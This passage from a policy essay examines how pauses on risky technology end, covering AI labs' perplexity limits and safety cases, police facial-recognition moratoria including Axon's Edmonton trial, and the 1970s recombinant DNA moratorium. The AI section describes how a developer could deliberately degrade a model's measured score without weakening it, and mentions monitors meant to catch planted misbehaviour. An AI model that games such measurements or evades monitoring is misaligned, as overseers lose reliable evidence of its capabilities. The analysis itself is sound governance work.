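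A neutral body could solve much of this by holding a secret collection of text and testing every company's models on it. Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and miscellaneous text, which suggests that companies need not agree on a perfect collection. They would need to give the body access to their models before reinforcement learning, and the body would have to replace the text regularly so that it did not leak into training.

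Deliberate manipulation would be harder to deal with. A company under a limit would want a worse score, and Kaplan thinks it could get one with almost no downside by adjusting how it trains the model, without making the model any weaker. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but accepts that a company set on sabotaging its own score could do so easily.

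Someone would therefore have to inspect the training as well as the score. Kaplan's post raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies. Neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Without such checks, each company would report a score that nobody else could reproduce and then decide whether its own monitoring was good enough to continue.

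### Whether a safety case should end a pause

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to attack one another's safety cases by the time they first use models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range. A case that survived those attacks would be a natural way to show that the milestone had been reached.

Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which makes forecasts about AI, argues against relying on safety cases in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. In the version Westover criticises, a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their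 concerns.

Westover first objects that this may stop a company too late. Thieves could steal its training methods before it had built a dangerous model, let alone deployed one. A company that waits until the last moment might also be unable to stop as quickly as it expected. And its rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now would require a sacrifice and show that the company was serious.

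Pachocki's proposal avoids part of this objection because his limit would apply to development as well as release. But the limit would still take effect only when models reached it, and it would not slow research into better methods. Until the limit has a number, it also has the same problem as promises about the future.

The second objection, from Westover, is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under great pressure to let development continue. They would probably approve dangerous models, and the companies would then carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". The claim that conditions make loosening easier to excuse would therefore apply even when the judge is independent, because an outside judge does not help much without an agreed way to judge the evidence.

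Westover also expects that companies would avoid tests in which their models might behave badly, since a bad result could stop the companies. Perplexity has an advantage here because a company computes the loss as a normal part of training, so it can't avoid the result by skipping a test.

Lifland, responding to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei for the AI Futures Project, writes that Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", while the project favours a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. He also believes that companies can build powerful AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His position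 answers the call for a pause, but not the objection that auditors couldn't recognise a good safety case.

Westover's own recommendations include a partial answer. As a temporary measure, Westover suggests options such as barring companies from using any model in AI research until it is six months old. Each model's restriction would expire automatically, so nobody would have to judge a safety case. But Westover also wants an international ban on AI that would last until there is "a science of how to safely build powerful AI". Someone would eventually have to make the difficult judgement of whether that science existed, and companies would press for an early decision.

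That could still be an improvement, because under a ban, a dispute about the evidence leaves development stopped, and auditors would have years to work out what good evidence looks like. The drawback is that safe and useful systems would also have to wait. Westover similarly warns that safety cases could cause too long a pause and let an adversary build powerful AI first. A ban carries at least as much of that risk, unless the adversary joins it.

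A narrower milestone would avoid some of the trouble with safety cases. Testers can measure what share of planted misbehaviour a monitor catches, even if they can't agree on whether the model is safe overall. But meeting this milestone proves less, because a model could pass every monitoring test and still be dangerous if criminals could misuse it.

### Exits in two earlier proposals

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, proposes that if a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause certain research and development and notify other developers, who should pause related work. The developers then analyse the danger and put precautions in place. They resume only if "certain safety thresholds" are reached.

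Alaga and Schuett consider four versions of the scheme. Pausing could be voluntary and rely on public pressure, or developers could agree to it collectively. A single auditor could test several developers' models, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. The last two versions include an outside judge, which neither OpenAI essay does.

This exit condition would be easier to test than Pachocki's, because it responds to a known problem. Suppose developers paused after a model gave novices useful help with a pathogen in 30 of 100 trials. They could have agreed before those trials to resume only if the same kind of attackers, with the same time and resources, succeeded in at most one of 100 new trials. The testers would need new questions, in case the model had learned to recognise the old ones. The other developers would each have to show that their models lacked the ability or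 had equally good protection.

This would not address dangers that the tests had missed, which are the ones that worry Pachocki. Alaga and Schuett also warn that an agreement between competitors to stop work could violate competition law, and Pachocki's common limits might face the same obstacle. Kaplan describes companies adopting the limits individually, which may carry less legal risk but would also make it easier for any one company to abandon them.

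The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Under these terms, a government would have to wait for both conditions to be met before lifting the prohibition, but it could also keep the prohibition after that.

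Neither condition sets a numerical threshold, although both could. A government could commission a survey of researchers and require, say, 80 per cent to agree that a particular plan was safe. It would have to decide who counts as a relevant scientist, which matters because many of the best-informed people work for companies that want to go ahead. The researchers would also need evidence to assess. The most useful evidence might come from systems close to superintelligence, which a broad prohibition could prevent anyone from building. In that case, scientists would have to reach agreement using weaker systems and theory.

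Public support is easier to measure because anyone can commission a poll. Outsiders could check the result without seeing a company's models, code or test scores, which they would need to see under Pachocki's proposal. But poll results depend heavily on wording, so the government would need to fix the question and the required majority before anyone began campaigning. Companies would also have a strong incentive to spend money on changing people's minds. Requiring the same majority in two polls a year apart would make it harder to meet the condition with a single advertising campaign.

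## Police facial recognition: three companies and three ways to end a moratorium

Facial recognition software searches a database of known faces for a likely match to a face in a picture. Between June 2019 and June 2020, three American companies publicly limited what they would supply to the police. Amazon stopped supplying the software to them for one year, Microsoft said it would wait for a national law, and Axon, the country's largest producer of police body cameras, accepted an ethics board's advice to wait for better evidence.

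These promises are older than any of the AI safety policies described so far, so there has been more time to see how their conditions for ending worked in practice. Amazon set an end date for its moratorium but later extended it. Microsoft was waiting for a law that does not appear to have been passed. Axon began testing face matching on police cameras in December 2025 without showing that the technology had met the board's conditions.

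### Amazon's date and Microsoft's law

On 10 June 2020, amid nationwide protests over racial injustice, Amazon announced that it would stop selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to the police for a year. Vanian (2020), in *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, noted that many activists and AI researchers feared such software was less accurate for women and people of colour. In a statement quoted by Input, Amazon said it hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". It continued to supply Rekognition to organisations that used it to help rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Courthouse News (2020) reported that Amazon did not answer questions about the ban, and that it was unclear whether the ban covered federal agencies.

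The one-year term was in effect a guess about how long Congress would take. But Amazon did not make the ban depend on what Congress did. Like a law with a sunset clause, the ban would lapse after a year unless Amazon renewed it, even if nobody had shown that the software had improved.

On 18 May 2021, about three weeks before its one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it indefinitely. ACLU of Washington (2021) quoted Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer for the civil liberties group, who said the threats from police use were "identical" to those of a year earlier. The end date had forced Amazon to make a decision, and campaigners knew in advance when it was due, but Amazon could have resumed sales without explaining why. The extension set no new end date, so Amazon no longer has to decide again by a fixed date.

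Microsoft made its promise the day after Amazon's first announcement. Its president, Brad Smith, said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place, grounded in human rights", according to The Hill's *Microsoft will not sell facial recognition tech to police without federal law* (2020). Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported that Microsoft was not then supplying the software to any US police department, so the promise affected only possible future sales.

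Anyone can check whether Congress has passed a law, but whether that law is "grounded in human rights" is a matter of opinion, and Microsoft did not say whose opinion would count. If Congress only required police to keep a record of their searches, Microsoft could argue that the law met this condition or that it did not.

That argument has not come up. In December 2025, an Associated Press article carried by Sentinel Colorado reported that several states and dozens of cities had tried to restrict police use of facial recognition. It mentioned no national law, and said the Trump administration was trying to block or discourage states from regulating AI. On its own terms, Microsoft's promise would therefore still apply more than five years after the company made it.

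Microsoft's condition is about the law, not error rates, so more accurate software would not end its moratorium. Congress could end it by passing a suitable law, even if the software was still biased. An outside event is a good condition for ending a moratorium if the main worry is that the police have no rules to follow, but a poor one if the worry is that the software misidentifies people.

### What Axon's ethics board asked for

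Axon, formerly Taser International, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The board had eleven outside members, with backgrounds in fields such as computer science, policing and civil liberties. Axon chose the first members and offered each $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, though some declined the money. The board could advise Axon but could not approve or block a product. Axon answered all of the board's requests for information.

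In April 2018 a coalition that included the ACLU and the NAACP had urged the board to reject real-time face recognition on body cameras. The coalition argued that no safeguard could make the technology acceptable, because false matches could be fatal and because it would discourage people from speaking and gathering freely. Greater accuracy would reduce false matches but make the second problem worse, because the cameras would be better at tracking protesters.

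The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) took a less absolute position. The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. At the least, nobody should deploy it until it worked with "far greater accuracy" and "equally well across races, ethnicities, genders, and other identity groups". The board also wanted evidence of real benefits before anyone discussed adopting a product, and an open, democratic process in any place that adopted one.

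Meeting the first two requirements, including better accuracy, would not have been enough to lift Axon's restriction. The board had only begun to discuss whether such cameras could ever be justified, and it would return to the question "if and when these prerequisites are met".

The board did not put a number on any of this. Its wording on equality also varies. Elsewhere in the report, it says the technology should not be used until there is "something approaching parity", which is a lower bar than working equally well. If a small gap between groups remained, careful readers could disagree about whether the condition was met.

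The board was more precise about what counted as good evidence. It wrote that a claim of 99 per cent accuracy means nothing without details such as the lighting, the distance to the face and whether the camera is moving. It preferred to discuss two separate rates: how often the software flags the wrong person (false positives) and how often it misses the right one (false negatives). Axon could have published both rates for each group at any time after 2019.

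### What Axon promised

The board had recommended that Axon commit not to develop face matching products at all. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, made a narrower promise. He said that, consistent with the board's recommendation, Axon would not be "commercializing face matching products on our body cameras at this time" (quoted in Complex).

Axon's statement therefore left room for research, and "at this time" did not commit the company to any particular test for changing its mind. The board's report set out evidence conditions, but Axon never clearly adopted them. Outsiders could easily have missed the difference. The Policing Project, the New York University centre that staffed the board, announced the news as *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off* its products, which sounds more permanent than what Smith said.

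The arrangement also depended on the board being there to judge the evidence. In 2022 eight members, by the Associated Press's count, resigned over Axon's plans for a Taser-equipped drone. They included Barry Friedman, a law professor who had chaired the board. The dispute was not about facial recognition, but the board lost many of the people who were supposed to decide whether the prerequisites had been met. Neither Axon's 2019 statement nor the board's report had named anyone to take over that job.

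### The trial in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras with face matching. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) reported that the cameras captured anyone within roughly four feet of the officer and sent the images to a cloud service.

The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) describes a trial in which up to 50 officers would wear the cameras on their normal shifts from 3 December until the end of the month. Matching would run whenever a camera was actively recording, but in a "Silent Mode" that gave officers no alerts. Trained officers would check possible matches later. The police would delete the still images after the trial and keep the original video under their usual rules.

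The software looked for people on two watch lists. One had 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for instance, violent, armed or likely to escape, and the other had 724 people wanted on serious warrants. The trial ran only in daylight, which was sensible for a first test, but the results would be of little use in judging how the cameras work at night, when poor light makes matching harder.

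The silent mode kept officers from acting on false matches, because they never heard about them. It did not protect the privacy of people who came near an officer, since the software compared their faces with the lists whether or not they had agreed.

Whether the trial loosened the commitment depends on which wording one applies. Axon said the trial was "not a launch", and a trial without sales is arguably consistent with a promise not to commercialise. But the board had said nobody should *deploy* the technology before it met the prerequisites, and putting it on working officers' cameras in public looks much like deployment. The board could have avoided the problem by stating separately what evidence a field trial and a finished product would each need.

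### Whether the 2019 conditions were met

Smith (2025) set out Axon's reasons in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, published on the day of the announcement. He recalled that Axon had paused in 2019 over bias, accuracy and oversight, but did not mention the board or its prerequisites. The table compares those prerequisites with the evidence that was public when the trial began.

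| What the board wanted in 2019 | What was public in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy | Axon said the technology was "significantly more accurate" but gave no error rates |
| Equal performance across groups | Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can affect accuracy more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of benefits | Police leaders' opinions and surveys of the public |
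| An open, democratic process | The police commission had raised no objection, but the privacy commissioner had not finished a review |

The second row is the most damaging for Axon. The company told the Associated Press that all facial recognition systems have this weakness, and that the trial was partly meant to show what training human reviewers need to deal with it. That is reasonable to study, but hard to reconcile with a condition that the technology should already work equally well. Axon did not say how large the gap was, so it may have been small enough to count as "something approaching parity".

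On accuracy, Axon may well have been right that the technology had improved. The missing error rates still matter a great deal, because most people who walk past a police officer are not on a watch list. The two lists together had about 7,000 names in a city of just over a million people, or about seven in every 1,000. Suppose the software scanned 1,000 people and was wrong about 1 per cent of them in each direction. It would probably find all seven listed people, but it would also flag about ten others, so most of its matches would be false. (Officers on calls probably meet listed people more often than that, which would improve the ratio.)

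Axon said it tuned the system to make false identifications extremely unlikely, even if that meant missing some people on the lists. The board had leaned towards this choice for law enforcement, where a false match can lead an officer to expect a hostile encounter. But Axon gave no figure for "extremely", so outsiders could not repeat the calculation for the actual system.

People in Edmonton also could not look up the software's record elsewhere, because Axon does not make its own matching model and declined to name the supplier. The supplier's name came out only in April 2026, when Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported, from documents that CBC News had obtained, that it was Corsight AI, an Israeli company. Essex Police in England had used Corsight's model for live facial recognition and had temporarily paused after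 an initial assessment indicated possible demographic bias. The British Standards Institution had given the company a mark of trust after an independent assessment. People in Edmonton would have found this mixed record useful in December.

As evidence of benefits, Smith cited a survey in which 78 per cent of American adults believed facial recognition could help find missing people and 74 per cent believed it could solve crimes faster. The board had asked for evidence that a problem existed, of how large it was and of whether the technology would help, which a survey of public opinion can't provide.

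Smith did publish a new test, that "the benefits must outweigh the cost and risks". This is weaker than the old one on bias, because a large enough benefit could now make up for unequal performance. He also wrote that the trial was a step "toward defining what that standard should be", although the board had defined much of it six years earlier. Axon would deploy the technology only once it could show the right balance through performance, oversight and transparency. This new relaxation condition has no figures, and Smith did not say that anyone outside Axon would judge whether Axon had met it. His post mentions an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, but only as a source of insights.

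He also argued that facial recognition was "already here" and that Axon was the right company to explore it because it had a record of pausing when appropriate. The "already here" claim resembles the marginal risk argument in OpenAI's clause on rivals. It is not very persuasive for body cameras, since Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, said it could add face matching to its cameras but had chosen not to use it for proactive identification, though it did not rule out doing so in the future.

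### Friedman's criticism and Axon's answer

"A pilot is a great idea," Friedman told the Associated Press, but he thought it also needed transparency and accountability, and that this one had neither. He said of Axon, "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead." He wanted the company to disclose its evaluations and show that the technology had improved since his board rejected it. He also thought neither the police nor a vendor should make the decision alone, without local legislators and rigorous scientific testing.

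Axon answered that this was early field research to learn how the technology performs and what safeguards it needs. The best argument for that position comes from the board's own report, which insisted on performance in real conditions, on a moving camera in changing light. Laboratory tests can't fully measure that. If the technology must be shown to work in the field before anyone may use it, and nobody may test it in the field, the condition can never be met.

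But Axon could have avoided this circular problem. It could have asked volunteers to walk past officers at different distances and in different light, with some of the volunteers on a mock watch list. Because the testers would have known who was on the list, they could have counted missed matches as well as false ones. Axon could also have published its laboratory results and a pass mark before the trial began. It could still have tested the system in public after either step.

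A trial of this size might also be too small to answer the question about bias. Suppose the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 lighter-skinned people and two in 1,000 darker-skinned people. Testers would need about 23,500 faces from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each of the 50 officers worked 15 shifts and recorded 20 people a shift, the trial would produce only 15,000 faces altogether. At ten times those error rates, about 2,300 faces from each group would be enough, but software with such high error rates would be hard to defend whether or not it was biased.

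### The privacy review and what happened in 2026

The main outside check was Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod. Her office received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment* quotes a newspaper report that her office might not finish its review until the trial was over. According to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*, McLeod said the police needed her approval first, while the police said they only had to submit the assessment.

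The Edmonton Police Commission, which oversees the force, had looked at the project in September 2025. Its chair, Ben Henderson, said the commission had no objections because the project was only a proof of concept that would collect data for further assessment. That is a defensible reason to approve a small test, but it also meant the commission did not have to decide whether the technology was good enough, which was the question the board's prerequisites addressed.

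A "critical fault" stopped all matching for one week of the roughly four-week trial. The police asked for a three-week extension into January, but it is unclear whether they got it. Without the extension, there would have been even fewer faces from which to judge bias.

Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported in April 2026 that the privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project. The documents obtained by CBC News had also raised privacy concerns, partly because they included wording that could allow sensitive data to be shared. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quotes Kate Robertson, who studies police technology at the University of Toronto lab, calling the trial "likely the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had seen in Canada. She also argued that the trial had no legal basis, which Henderson disputed.

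Henderson expected the police to issue a report before taking any further action. Neither the police nor Axon appears to have published results yet. If the report includes error rates for different groups, outsiders will be able to compare them with the 2019 prerequisites for the first time, but only after the test that those prerequisites might have delayed.

Face matching has not become standard on Axon's cameras everywhere. Biometric Update reported in July that the Axon body cameras in a plan Ottawa's police board approved in 2026 would have no built-in facial recognition. In October, Axon (2026) announced a camera with better battery life and 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. Axon's ethics board had pointed out in 2019 that batteries were too weak to scan faces throughout a shift, so an officer would have to trigger each scan. Designers could require a reason or a supervisor's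 approval at that point, but improved hardware may make continuous scanning practical.

### The same trial under the other two exits

Amazon's and Microsoft's exit conditions would have applied to the Edmonton trial quite differently. If Axon had set a one-year limit like Amazon's in June 2019, its promise would have expired in June 2020 unless renewed, and Axon could have let it expire without any evidence. But renewing it every year would have required six public decisions before the Edmonton trial, and people could have asked for Axon's latest error rates each time. Because Axon's actual promise said "at this time", the company never had to raise the subject until it was ready to start the trial.

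Microsoft's condition would not have stopped the trial, because its promise covered only police departments in the United States. Smith wrote that Axon was deliberately starting outside the US, in places where use of the technology was already expanding. If a company promises to hold off until one country passes a law, the promise needs to cover sales everywhere, or the company can start in another country. Even a condition that referred to Canadian law would have led to an argument, since Robertson and Henderson disagree about what that law already allows.

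The board's conditions didn't stop the trial either, but they let critics such as Friedman point to a published standard and say what evidence was missing. Nobody could have done that if the moratorium had only had an end date. But Friedman was no longer in a position to demand the evidence. Axon could have fixed that in 2022, before it had a trial it wanted to run, by naming a successor to judge whether the prerequisites had been met.

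## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the evidence that ended it

Axon started its trial without publishing the evidence its ethics board had asked for. The molecular biologists who stopped some of their own experiments in 1974 came closer to keeping their word. They called for research into the hazards, government scientists did some of it, and the rules became less strict over the next eight years. But the biologists ended the moratorium after only seven months, when they had hardly any evidence about the hazards.

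Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. For example, they can put a frog gene into a bacterium, which then copies the gene each time it divides. Most early experiments used *Escherichia coli*. Strains of this species live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, so researchers worried that a dangerous piece of DNA might escape and spread.

### The wording of the 1974 letter

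In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

Paul Berg of Stanford University chaired the group, which wrote on behalf of a branch of the US National Academy of Sciences. The other signers were David Baltimore, Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. Boyer and Cohen had recently joined two pieces of DNA that confer antibiotic resistance and put them into *E. coli*, so the signers were restricting work that some of them led.

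The deferral would last until scientists had "better evaluated" the hazards or until "adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". Either a lower estimate of the risk or stronger protection would be enough to end it. The signers did not define "better" or "adequate". Taken literally, an evaluation showing that the hazards were severe would also have ended the deferral.

At the end of the letter, they used weaker wording and urged colleagues to wait until "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". Attempts that failed to evaluate the hazards would still have met the first condition.

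The two passages mix up completing a process with obtaining a result. A committee completes a process by meeting, whatever it decides, but a condition that requires a result is met only if the evidence comes out a particular way. For example, the signers could have asked for proof that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA do not infect animals.

They did, however, arrange for someone to look for evidence, which Axon's board had not done. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to form a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

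### Asilomar ends the pause

About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Watson called on the second day for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, immediately asked what had changed in the previous six months.

Scientists had learned little about the hazards in that time, but they had better ideas about containment. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted "biological containment", which meant using organisms too weak to survive outside the laboratory. One group worked late into the night and by morning had a design on paper for a safer version of a virus that infects bacteria.

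On the last day, the participants voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's statement: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Four or five people opposed the organisers' full statement, including Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording.

The conference therefore relied on the part of the condition about preventing spread. The condition had probably not been met, since scientists still had to build and test many of the weakened organisms. However, the participants kept some experiments off limits and adopted the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* recounts. Under that principle, scientists could later argue for lighter containment if they found that the risk was lower.

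### Guidelines without a way to change them

NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the agency's guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. The official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, states that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions than these guidelines did.

NIH set four levels of physical containment. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, compares the lowest, P1, to a hospital's microbiology laboratory. P2 added safety cabinets for some work, and P3 drew air inwards through the whole laboratory. At P4, researchers reached through glove ports into airtight cabinets. NIH also set three levels for how weak the bacteria had to be. The lowest allowed *E. coli* K-12, a strain grown in laboratories since the 1920s. The higher ones required versions of K-12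 that were even less likely to survive if they escaped.

Each kind of experiment required a specified combination of the two. In 1977, work with tumour-virus DNA required a P4 laboratory, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and few existed.

NIH expected to revise the guidelines often but included no procedure for doing so. Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months, yet they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, suggests in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that any proposed change may have looked like a violation of a fixed code. If NIH had published in 1976 a condition for loosening the guidelines, it could have shown critics that it had always planned to change them when the evidence changed.

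### What the experts concluded at Falmouth

In June 1977, experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to discuss whether recombinant DNA could turn the K-12 strain of E. coli into a dangerous germ. They agreed that the strain was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA would not make it cause disease.

The people at Asilomar had heard similar evidence but had little time to consider it, and many of them knew little about infections. Ephraim Anderson, a British doctor who had traced typhoid outbreaks, had asked one panel there how many of its members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Fredrickson later regretted that specialists in infection had not helped write the guidelines.

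The experts at Falmouth could have concluded that K-12 was dangerous, so the meeting produced a result as well as completing a process. But they relied largely on what was already known about the strain. They also addressed only one of the fears, and left open whether DNA from a tumour virus might harm an animal even if the bacterium carrying it never caused an infection.

### The polyoma experiments

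Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH tested that possibility with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can give them tumours. They wanted to know whether mice could catch polyoma from copies of its DNA made in *E. coli*.

A critic asked a federal court in May 1977 to block the study, but the court refused in March 1978. The dispute shows how hard it can be to meet a condition that requires evidence of safety. Researchers could find out whether the material was dangerous only by making some, which was what worried the critics. The researchers could limit the danger by using a mouse virus and strict containment.

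Chan and colleagues (*Science*, 1979) inserted polyoma DNA into a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, and tested both the altered phage and its DNA in mice and in lab-grown mouse cells.

Some phages carried one copy of the polyoma DNA and others carried two. Polyoma DNA is normally a closed loop, and scientists have to cut it open to insert it into a phage. The phages with two copies were the harder test because two copies joined end to end still contain one complete, uncut sequence, which could close up into a working virus inside a mouse cell.

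| Material tested | Injected into mice | Given to mice by mouth |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of polyoma DNA | Not infectious | No infection found |
| Two copies | At least ten million times less infectious than the virus | No infection found |

Infecting a mouse by injection would take at least ten million times as much of the two-copy material as of the virus. The oral results mattered most for the original fear, because people were far more likely to swallow stray bacteria than to inject them.

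These results undermined the rule that required P4 laboratories for tumour-virus DNA. The rule made sense if copying the DNA in bacteria might give it a new and more dangerous way to spread. But polyoma DNA copied in bacteria was much less infectious than the virus itself, and biologists had long handled animal viruses on open benches, so it was hard to justify requiring airtight cabinets for the copied DNA.

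The results did not apply to the rules about toxins or antibiotic resistance. A bacterium that makes a toxin could poison someone without infecting their cells, so researchers would need a different experiment to measure that risk.

### How NIH loosened the rules

NIH published its first major revision in December 1978, more than two months before the polyoma paper appeared. Anyone who wanted to check the revision against that paper had to wait until the revision was in force. NIH had stronger public support for easing the rules on K-12, from the Falmouth meeting and from several years of experiments without harm. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) records that NIH published further revisions after the polyoma results came out.

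| Published | Main loosening |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for experiments in general, and no rules for those with the lowest estimated risk |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of studies |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments with other host cells |
| July 1981 | No rules for work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
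| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

Talbot writes that NIH-supported risk experiments were part of the scientific case for these changes. The case was clearest for K-12, because the Falmouth meeting dealt with the strain itself and the polyoma experiments tested viral DNA copied in *E. coli*. It was weaker for other hosts, which needed their own evidence.

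The 1978 revision also set out how NIH could change the rules again. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, and the committee had to discuss it in public and vote. NIH then published a final decision. The procedure included no standard for what evidence would justify loosening the rules, but critics could see each proposal and object before it took effect.

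The committee did not approve every loosening. In April 1981 it considered a plan to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties for breaking it. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium, helped write the plan. A working group rejected the voluntary code, and in February 1982 the full committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules compulsory and required advance review of certain experiments.

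### Interested judges and untested hazards

Critics doubted whether molecular biologists could judge their own field fairly. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) reported that Harvard researchers held $528,627 in NIH grants for recombinant DNA work and Stanford's biochemists $1,439,676. It argued that the scientists could not be expected to put the public interest first, because strict rules threatened their grants and chances of recognition. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that Boyer also helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

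Rowe sat on the NIH advisory committee while leading experiments that could affect its rules. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* recounts that NIH funded most of the research it regulated, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called an irreconcilable conflict of interest. At Asilomar, Berg had chosen the guests, and the activist group Science for the People had asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say.

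The best reply is that the same scientists had started the moratorium against their own interests. That shows they took the risk seriously in 1974, but not that they judged later evidence fairly. The changes NIH made in 1978 are more reassuring. It enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. The health secretary took over appointing the committee's members. This broader committee refused to make the rules voluntary.

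A second criticism, made by the historian Susan Wright and reported by Grist, was that the planners of the risk experiments chose weakened bacteria that were unlikely to do harm. Wright cited a meeting transcript in which one planner called the choice "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Another thought using known disease-causing bacteria would make more scientific sense but be politically unwise.

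If researchers mostly used K-12, regulators needed to know what K-12 would do, and weakened bacteria were the right choice for answering that question. But a harmless result with weakened bacteria is little evidence of what would happen with a strain that already causes disease. The transcript is good evidence that public relations influenced the design.

Wright also said that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, and that the result never appeared in a major journal. Chan and colleagues did report in *Science* on material they described as far weaker than the virus, but not as harmless. If Wright meant other experiments, that paper does not settle the dispute.

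The experiments also left out many possible hazards. One of the Asilomar working groups had listed three: a bacterium might make something toxic, become better at causing disease or living in new places, or pass on DNA that infected a plant or animal. The Falmouth experts dealt mainly with the second, and only for K-12. The polyoma team tested the third with one virus in one animal, and neither group addressed the first.

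Later experience helps fill those gaps. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. The early part of that record is less convincing because many laboratories were still using strict containment. But NIH removed its rules for most K-12 work in 1981, and the National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic germ.

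That record suggests that loosening the restrictions was safe, at least as far as epidemics are concerned, but it cannot show that scientists had met the 1974 condition when they voted at Asilomar. The conference and the committee also seem to have delayed recombinant DNA research only modestly, by two or three years at most by Walters's estimate.

### A pause that ended with a new review

The US government later paused another kind of biological research and ended the pause on different terms. In October 2014 it stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which give a germ new abilities. The pause covered work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease in mammals. It would last until the government had finished deliberating and adopted a new policy.

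NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a new system for reviewing such proposals before funding them. This met the government's own condition for ending the pause, and anyone could check that the new policy existed. But the condition did not require any particular finding about risk, and officials did not claim that the experiments had become less dangerous.

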